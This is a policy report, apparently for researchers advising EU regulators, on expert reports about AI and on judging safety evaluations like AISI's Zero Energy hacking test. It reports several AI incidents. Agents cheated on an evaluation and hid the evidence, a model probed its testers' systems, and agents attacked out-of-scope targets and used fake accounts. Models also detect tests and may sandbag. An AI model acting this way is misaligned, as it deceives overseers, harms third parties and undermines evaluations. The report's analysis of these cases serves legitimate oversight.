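A useful report would identify the internal records that could confirm the claim. The AI Office could then demand those records from the company without revealing how it knew about them.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Who can use it | Time needed | Access to confidential data | Right to publish | Must anyone reply? |
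|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation contract | Organisations that win a tender | About three years, plus the bid | The Commission's private tests | Not the private tests | Yes, the Commission is the client |
| Evaluation of one model | Experts from a list, the panel or a tender | Varies with the case | Yes, up to the model's weights | Not confidential findings | The provider must give access |
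| Research grant | Mainly universities, institutes and companies | Usually several years | Normally none | Yes | Applicants get a decision |
| Public consultation | Anyone | A few days, often within a four-week window | None | Yes | No |
| AI Office workshop | Experts who apply | Probably a day or less | Normally none | Yes, their own work | No |
| Staff job or secondment | Mostly EU citizens; secondees need their employer's support | Full-time | Yes, where the job requires it | Some research, but not confidential files | Not applicable |
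| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | A few hours, with a possible risk to their career | They already have it | Only in limited circumstances | No clear deadline for the AI Office |

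## Expert reports for governments: the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel and California

Governments also ask experts to review research, so a finding can reach officials who have never heard of the researcher. The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI do not recommend policies. California's governor asked for policy advice in 2024, and a year later he signed a law that follows much of it.

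### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the 220-page second edition on 3 February 2026.

More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, and more than 30 of them wrote it. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), outside specialists read early drafts. A full draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, nominated the panel's members. Eighteen companies commented, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

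The writers had to consider all these comments but could reject them. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. The British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, provide the secretariat, but Bengio has final responsibility for the text. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and neither the panel nor the report endorses any regulatory approach.

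#### How the writers handle disagreement

Contributors to the International AI Safety Report disagree about a great deal. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or supporting government. This lets critics take part without accepting every sentence, but it also means that a famous contributor's name is not evidence that they agree with a particular claim.

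Where the evidence doesn't settle a question, the International AI Safety Report gives a range. It says AI progress could plausibly slow down before 2030, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. The second edition also uses scenarios and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The range reflects the uncertainty, but a regulator deciding how many evaluators to hire for 2028 still has to choose which of the three possibilities to plan for.

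Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. The report is meant to ease this dilemma by setting out what researchers know and don't know.

#### Why there are updates between editions

The team published two shorter updates in late 2025. Its members had argued that AI was changing too fast for one report a year, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The first update, in October, covered new capabilities and their implications for biological risk, cyberattacks and human oversight. The second, in November, covered safeguards. For instance, Bengio and colleagues reported that skilled attackers with ten attempts could still get past models' defences about half the time.

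Such figures go out of date quickly. The 2026 edition reported that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and this estimate was out of date well before the end of the year. A press release issued by the report's Office of the Chair on the day of publication, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), stated that agents could complete some tasks of "multiple hours". The two figures are compatible if agents sometimes succeed at long tasks but reliably complete only short ones. Officials who quote either figure need to know what success rate it refers to.

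#### Its influence on EU rules

The first edition appeared between the second and third drafts of the Code of Practice, in time to inform it. The drafters defined loss of control more broadly than the report did.

The clearest connection between the International AI Safety Report and the EU's Scientific Panel is the people who have worked on both. Maksym Andriushchenko, who led work on a chapter of the report's 2026 edition, now sits on the panel. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and three other members, Adam Gleave, Marius Hobbhahn and Miles Brundage, informally reviewed the report. They can bring its evidence into the panel's discussions, but outsiders can't tell from this overlap whether the report changed any decision.

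The Code could give the International AI Safety Report a more formal role. When identifying risks, companies that have signed the Code's safety chapter must consider information from initiatives that the AI Office endorses for this purpose. If the office endorsed the report, these companies would have to consider its relevant findings.

The report has become less useful for other parts of the AI Act. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but Bengio and colleagues limited the second edition to "emerging risks" from the most capable AI, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the new UN panel. An official working on discrimination in recruitment tools will find less in it than before.

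### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that the Assembly had appointed 40 members to three-year terms from more than 2,600 candidates. The panel's first co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

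The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes annual reports and shorter briefs on new developments, and does not cover military uses of AI. Its *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) describes the panel's task as documenting where scientists agree and disagree, without prescribing policy. UN officials support the members' work but do not review or approve the findings.

#### The brief on the OpenAI incident

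The panel published its first brief on 21 September 2026, about two months after the attack on Hugging Face and 18 days before the EU's panel held its special meeting. Unlike the European Commission, it could not demand documents from the companies, so it relied on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had already disclosed, METR's investigation and earlier research. Using existing material probably helped it to finish quickly.

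Bengio said in the press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The environment is the easiest of these to fix. The panel found that the company had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a passage listing failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response.

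The panel was more worried about the agents' goal. AI systems usually make fewer mistakes from lack of knowledge as they become more capable, but better planning makes a system with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it. In this incident, many agents tried to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence, though no developer had asked them to. The panel concluded that current training methods can produce such goals, and that safeguards may stop working once agents understand them well enough to plan around them.

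One incident cannot show how common this is. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it kept its account of the incident separate from its discussion of more capable agents. It noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, which is a good reason to share reports across borders.

The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down. The Code of Practice uses similar wording, possibly because Bengio contributed to both texts. An experiment on whether people can stop an agent is therefore relevant to both.

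#### Whether the panel recommended action

According to the panel's web page, the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reviews approaches from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options "rather than issuing recommendations". These include incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards.

Press coverage dropped this distinction within a day. dpa-AFX reported that the panel had called for safeguards to be adapted, and Legit.ng ran the headline *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*. The journalists had some reason for this, because the panel's own press release quoted a member, Qinghua Lu, saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The panel therefore risked looking like a campaigner without having proposed anything precise enough for a government to adopt.

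#### How governments responded

On the day the brief came out, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint call to keep the most advanced AI under human control. At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries supported the call, according to the Office of the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They must have negotiated the text beforehand, so the call is not evidence that the brief persuaded them, although both texts drew on the same events.

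The leaders made the kind of proposals the panel had avoided. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents and to explore a UN institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the call, which is not binding. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at that point.

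Guterres supported both the brief and the leaders' call, and asked experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel's work. That week, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulating AI, according to El Cronista. The panel's findings should next inform the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May 2027.

### California's working group and SB 53

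In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, undergo yearly audits and be able to shut their models down. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how risky their use was. On the same day, he announced that three experts would help the state develop rules based on evidence. They were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

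The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. Its two lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, also helped write the International AI Safety Report. Another author, Anka Reuel, was a vice-chair for the EU's Code of Practice.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy offered principles, such as requiring companies to disclose how they test models, without arguing for or against any particular bill. It went further than the International AI Safety Report but left lawmakers to choose the wording and the penalties.

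State senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, was already working on a new bill, SB 53, which originally protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In July, about three weeks after the report came out, Wiener added requirements to publish safety policies and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

| The working group's advice | SB 53 as signed | Result |
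|---|---|---|
| Companies should disclose safety and security practices and the tests they run before release | Large developers publish a safety framework, and every frontier developer publishes a report with each new model | Adopted |
| Companies should disclose how they acquire training data | No such duty, though a separate 2024 law requires summaries of training data | Left out |
| The state should collect reports of harmful incidents | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger; the public can also report | Adopted for a narrow set of incidents |
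| Whistleblower protection could extend to dangers that break no law, and perhaps to contractors | It covers warnings of catastrophic danger, but only from employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | Adopted in part |
| Outside researchers who test models in good faith should have legal protection | Large developers describe how far they involved outside evaluators | Protection left out |
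| Compute should normally be combined with other measures, and thresholds should be updated | The threshold is 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue; a state agency recommends updates | Adopted in part |

The revenue test does not quite follow the advice of the working group, which was sceptical of thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics because a small company can build a dangerous model. Wiener's July version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before the final vote.

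Some of these ideas predated the report, since SB 1047 had already included safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The report probably helped by showing which parts of the vetoed bill the governor could accept. Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed the advice of experts he had chosen, and companies could accept disclosure more easily than liability or a shutdown requirement. This is the best-documented case of the three because of the timing of the July amendments and a reference to the working group in the law's opening findings.

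#### What Europe could borrow

California's law has wording that could help with the dispute over models in testing. A critical safety incident can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law exempts tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's agents were in a test of their hacking skills, so the exemption might not have applied to them. The Commission could draw a similar line in its guidelines, requiring companies to report deception they weren't testing for, but not every result of deliberate deception tests.

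Nicolas Moës, vice-chair of the EU's Scientific Panel, argued at a conference in New York in September that the rules in California and the EU push companies to adapt their models worldwide. Training a frontier model costs too much for a company to build a separate one for each jurisdiction, according to El Cronista's account of the discussion. This argument is more convincing for training than for paperwork, since a company can easily send an incident report to the authorities in California and not to those in the EU.

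### A European body that chose to recommend

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies advises the Commission and can choose its own topics. On 16 November 2026, it published a joint statement with the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, which also advises the Commission. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the two groups recommend enforcing the AI Act effectively and not weakening existing law. They would let low-risk uses develop faster, but want stronger tests and human oversight for AI that is highly autonomous or hard to withdraw once in use.

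They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI without depending on the companies that build it. That supports the Commission's plan for a new evaluation body, but the Commission had announced it before the statement appeared. Their advice to learn from near misses could have more effect, because the Code of Practice doesn't require companies to report near misses as incidents. Such a requirement would still need a definition of a near miss and a reporting deadline.

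### Whether experts should recommend

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it. China nominated an expert to the report's advisory panel, and would have had less reason to do so if the writers had planned to tell it how to regulate its companies. But neutrality was not enough to keep every important government involved. The report's list of nominating countries doesn't include the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

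A report can be political even if it makes no recommendations. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that scientists make political choices when they decide what counts as a risk or an opportunity. Its example is the UN panel's support for spreading AI quickly to poorer countries, which could make them more dependent on a few large companies. The decision to drop bias and privacy from the International AI Safety Report also determined which problems governments would hear about.

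Still, governments have reason to want some distance between the evidence and the advice, because a government that dislikes a recommendation may dismiss the findings too. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific panels lose authority if they neglect either political legitimacy or credibility.

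As chair of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio leaves policymakers to decide how to respond. Speaking as a researcher, he told Transformer that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. Separating the two roles lets him argue for a policy without committing 100 colleagues to it, though readers may not always notice which role a quotation belongs to.

Recommendations can also succeed at the UN. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres said that an earlier group of UN experts, which had a mandate to propose policies, recommended creating the scientific panel. Governments could agree to this because it committed them to studying AI, not regulating it. They would find it much harder to agree on a limit for training compute.

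California's working group had an easier job because it advised one government, which had asked for policy advice and had a bill before its legislature. The EU's Scientific Panel is in a similar position. It advises a single regulator that already has the power to act, and its rules provide for recommendations. It gains little by staying silent on what the AI Office should do. If its members disagree, they can set out two or three options, with the evidence for each and its estimated cost to companies.

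A researcher with a new result can serve both kinds of report. The International AI Safety Report can cite a paper with clear methods and error ranges. A separate note of a page or two, with proposed wording, is more useful to people drafting a rule. Because the note is separate, an official who rejects the proposal can still use the result.

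## What a safety evaluation must show before a regulator can rely on it

The AI Office may have to defend any decision based on a researcher's result against the provider's lawyers, so it needs to know what a test can prove. It could consider, for example, a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 1 December 2026, in which two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. Cyber offence is one of the four risks that signatories of the Code of Practice must assess.

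### The Zero Energy test

AISI spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network simulates a fictional company with separate sections for corporate, management and research computers. An AI agent starts with a connection to the network but no password. To succeed, it must recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the research section administrator's password.

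AISI did not plant a route to the target, and Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete one. Yet AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the test in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected no public model to solve it in 2026.

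The AI Office would probably have to run its own evaluation before asking OpenAI for stronger protections against misuse of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's result could be the reason for starting one.

### Whether the test measures the risk

A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers say it measures. AISI says the models can take over a hardened simulated network on their own. The AI Office would want to know whether the models can help attackers do serious damage to real organisations, which is a broader question.

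Zero Energy was easier than a real attack in several ways. It had automated protection on its machines but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines. AISI said they had in effect started from "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

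However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many companies' systems. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can go from a foothold to full control of a small, well-configured network. It is weaker evidence that they can get in from outside, and no evidence that they can avoid a competent security team. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is the main question for misuse.

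Cheating can also invalidate a test. In an earlier hacking test, which AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the testers' systems. AISI says its counts of such attempts are lower bounds because its monitoring may miss some. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, which removes one way to cheat, but a regulator should still ask whether anyone read the records of the successful runs.

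### Whether the testers got the model's best performance

Elicitation means giving a model the tools, time and instructions it needs to perform at its best. Without it, a model may fail a test only because the testers gave up too early.

The number of tokens a model may use makes a large difference to its test results. In May 2026, AISI compared models on hacking tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, or 29 times as many. Its fastest run cost about $50, against a median of $168, so even that run probably used around 20 million. With the May limit, AISI would probably have recorded no successes, and a regulator might have concluded that the model was harmless.

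AISI says that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could all improve the results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI's belief that the models' capabilities "likely exceed" what the test showed. This uncertainty weakens any claim that GPT-5.6 Sol is safe because it failed, but not the case for stronger protections, since the models have already shown that they can do the task.

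### How uncertain the result is

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. Twelve successes in a row do not prove that a model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve the same result about one time in 20. The lower bound on the success rate is therefore 78% at 95% confidence.

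The larger uncertainty comes from AISI using only one network. A hundred more runs on it would give a more precise success rate for Zero Energy but would not show how the model performs on a different network. AISI would have to build several networks to test that.

Uncertainty matters even more when a test finds nothing. Suppose a harmful behaviour appears in 0 of 100 trials. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of 100 clean trials is (1 − *p*)^100. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

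(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3%. A convenient rule is to divide three by the number of clean trials.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the rate | Most occurrences to expect in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A hundred clean trials cannot rule out 30,000 occurrences in a million uses, although the true rate may well be zero. A model that people use ten million times a day could therefore produce 300,000 occurrences a day. Running more trials is rarely practical for long tasks. At Zero Energy's median price of $168, three million runs would cost about $500 million.

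The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. The second assumption is often a bigger problem than the statistics. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes an AISI experiment in which GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software projects that were outside its assignment. It did so in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they forbade it, a difference far too large to be chance. A regulator therefore needs to know what instructions the agents had and how often real users give similar ones.

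Small samples can be informative when the behaviour is common. In the July incident at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% range of roughly 10% to 36%. The range is too wide to distinguish Mythos 5 from a slightly better model, but even a rate of 10% would justify an investigation.

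### Whether another team can repeat the test

To repeat Zero Energy, another team would need the network, the software that runs the agent, the scoring rules and a version of the model without its safeguards. AISI has the same reason as the Commission to keep its tests private, so the AI Office could ask to use the network in confidence or have a contractor build a similar one.

In the meantime, it could look at other tests of the same model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found that GPT-6 Astra was much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, the results were:

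| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Two teams with different tests found a sharp improvement, so it is unlikely to be an accident of Zero Energy's design. But this doesn't repeat AISI's experiment, and it covers GPT-6 Astra, not the newer GPT-6.2. Unexpectedly, both models also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Either the labels don't reflect what is difficult for AI models, or there are too few challenges to tell. A regulator should find out which before basing a rule on whether a model passes "Hard".

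### Whether it applies to the model on the EU market

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, days before OpenAI released the model. A regulator cannot tell from the name alone whether the tested and released versions are identical. Shah reports that, a month after the first version of Claude Mythos Preview came out, a newer checkpoint (a saved version) completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. The AI Office should therefore ask OpenAI to confirm in writing whether EU customers use the same weights that AISI tested.

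A bigger difference is that AISI disabled the safeguards, so its results do not describe what an ordinary customer can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors users and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The AI Office would therefore need a test in which skilled attackers use the released product over days, with the monitoring switched on.

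AISI's result matters for EU security even if those safeguards work well, because someone could steal the model's weights. The NCSC also expects models with downloadable weights to reach similar hacking ability during 2027, and anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards.

### Whether a score tells anyone to act

Solving Zero Energy has no legal consequences. The Code lets each company define its own capability tiers, so the most useful threshold for the AI Office is OpenAI's own. OpenAI already places both Astra models in its "critical" category for cybersecurity. SecurityWeek reports that, according to OpenAI, this classification requires additional safeguards before release. The office could use AISI's result as independent support for the classification, then check whether the promised safeguards exist and work.

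It is harder to hold a company to a threshold it has not stated clearly. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi makes this complaint about the biological tests in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model. In one exercise, graders estimated that it would take 15 working days to reproduce participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier one. The blogger agrees that the model has not reached Anthropic's next threshold, but asks what higher number would have meant that it had. Without that number, neither a regulator nor the public can tell how close the model is to the threshold.

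Better measurement cannot set an accuracy threshold by itself, because somebody has to decide which errors are acceptable. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app that claims to detect skin cancer with 99.8% accuracy. Because this cancer is rare, a program that always answered "no cancer" could score about as well across the whole population while missing every case. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming technical standard to leave most of that judgement to providers.

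A regulator has to decide whether one success in 12 is too many for hacking, since an attacker may need to succeed only once. Researchers can show the consequences of each threshold, but they have no special authority to choose one.

### When a model suspects that it is in a test

In December 2026, AISI reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as part of a wider problem, in which several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Bengio and colleagues had warned in February that more models could tell a test from real use, so testers might miss dangerous capabilities.

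A model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested, so its good behaviour in a test may not show how it will behave with real customers. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 trials, but in 960 of them its written output mentions a possible test. If only the other 40 trials were informative, the upper bound on the rate of harmful behaviour would rise from 0.3% to about 7%. That figure may be too high, because detecting a test does not always change behaviour, or too low, because a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

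Measuring whether a model suspects it is being tested is therefore not enough. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 examined the model's internal workings and found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. This measure is stricter than AISI's, because a model can consider that it is in a test without acting on the idea. But the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

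Safety tests can make a model's behaviour look worse, as well as better, than it is in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about what a test is checking respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models even though the measured rates were wrong.

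A company can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model thought or wrote that it was in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated recreation of AISI's July incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

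Newer Claude models attacked less in AISI's tests but more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Researchers could help settle this by giving models the same task in more and less realistic settings and checking the results against records of real use. OpenAI replays real conversations with different models for a similar purpose, but warns that simulated responses from software tools can still reveal that the conversation is a test.

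A model's awareness that it is being tested is less of a problem for a result like Zero Energy, because a model cannot fake recovering a password, though it could fail on purpose. The AI Office can therefore trust a demonstrated capability more than an apparent inability or an absence of observed misbehaviour.

### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Many of these weaknesses are common in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies from the previous ten years for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. It found recurring complaints about poor documentation, test questions that had leaked into training data, developers gaming their scores and tests that did not measure what they claimed to. Because the studies were chosen for discussing shortcomings, the review cannot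 show how common each one is.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices. Most of the benchmarks did not report whether differences between models were statistically significant, and most were hard to replicate.

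Some of these faults are quick to fix. A team that already has its scores can calculate a range in minutes, and publishing code usually takes days. Establishing construct validity takes more work, because someone has to compare the test's results with what happens outside the test.

### Acting while tests are still weak

Some argue that regulators should wait for validated tests. A decision based on a bad test could keep a useful model from European customers, and the Court of Justice might then annul the decision. Companies would also learn to pass the test whether or not their models became safer.

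The opposite view is that providers should have to show that their models are safe enough, because they have the best access to the evidence and profit from the release. If regulators wait for a perfect test, the model may be out of date before they can act. EU rules already put part of this burden on providers, for instance when a provider disputes its model's systemic-risk status.

Companies have sometimes accepted this principle themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 without waiting for proof that the models were dangerous, because tests could not rule out that they would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

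No provider can prove that a harmful behaviour will never happen. Even if it never appears in three million trials, it could still occur in one case in a million. A rule that puts the burden of proof on providers therefore has to specify how much evidence is enough. Otherwise, the regulator could reject any model at will.

Regulators should demand stronger evidence for more drastic measures. Haigh said that Zero Energy did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, yet the NCSC still told British organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. If the NCSC is wrong, those organisations lose some time. The AI Office could likewise send OpenAI questions based on AISI's result alone. Before requesting stronger protections, it should test the released version with its safeguards on. To take the model off the market, it would need evidence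 that those safeguards fail in practice and that lesser measures would not be enough.

### What to send with a paper

A paper written for other researchers may leave an official to work out most of this alone. The researcher can attach a page that answers the obvious questions. For AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, it might look like this:

| What to supply | What it would contain for Zero Energy |
|---|---|
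| Data and code | The result of every run and the code for the statistics, with the attack records available through a secure channel |
| Model version | A pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested from 10 to 13 November 2026, with OpenAI's exact identifier |
| Test conditions | Safeguards and internet off, no security team, the token budget, the supporting software and the router mistake |
| Legal duty concerned | The provider's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which for signatories of the Code include cyber offence |
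| What the result does not show | That the model can break in from outside, avoid a competent security team or carry out the attack with its safeguards on |

AISI reported much of this itself, including the router mistake, which its review of the network had missed. Admitting such a mistake early is sensible for any researcher whose work may be used in an enforcement case, because the provider's experts will look for it. The statement of what the result does not show should be on the first page, because some officials will read only that page.

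## What studies of officials show about the use of research

A clear summary of a sound test is useful only if officials act on it. Economists have measured how often mayors, city departments and development officials do so. Their studies are about tax letters and school programmes, not AI, but they show that officials can believe a finding and still not act on it.

### Telling mayors about a finding

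Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with Brazil's confederation of municipalities to test whether information alone changes policy. They chose a simple policy, a letter reminding residents to pay their taxes. Earlier trials had shown that such letters work. In Peru, for example, a plain reminder raised compliance by 10%.

The team randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors attending a convention to a 45-minute session. A local presenter explained what the trials had found, showed a sample letter and handed out a short brief. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors the team had invited phoned the town halls. In the uninvited group, 32% of towns used reminders. Attending the session made a town about 10 percentage points more likely to use them.

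That is a large effect for 45 minutes, but the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% range from roughly zero to 21. The estimate also applies only to mayors who attended because of the invitation. The average effect across everyone the team invited is about four points.

Hjort and colleagues conclude that a lack of information was holding policy back. They acknowledge that simply learning that reminder letters exist may have been enough for some mayors, and that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The letters were also cheap, easy to send and uncontroversial, and they brought in money. Few findings about AI safety lead to measures with all these advantages.

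In a second experiment, the team asked 764 officials, mostly mayors, to guess how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores in their own town. The officials could then use lottery tickets for a trip to the United States to buy the result of a real study, and on average they offered tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, they moved their guesses about a third of the way towards it on average, although about a quarter of them did not change their guess.

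Officials gave larger studies more weight, but probably not enough. A study in Colombia had almost 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica. Under the researchers' assumptions, officials should have given the Colombian study about 11 times as much weight relative to what they already believed, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much.

### What US cities did with their own trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses behavioural science to improve public services. Most of the trials compared versions of a letter or email, such as a plainer notice about an unpaid traffic fine.

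The cities later used a tested message in only 27% of cases, even though city staff had helped design each trial and had dealt with legal and political objections beforehand, and the changes cost little.

| Type of trial | Share in which the city used the new message |
|---|---|
| The message had no effect or a negative one | 25% |
| The effect was positive but not statistically significant | 25% |
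| The effect was positive and statistically significant | 30% |
| The city had sent a similar message before the trial | 67% |
| The city sent the message for the first time in the trial | 12% |

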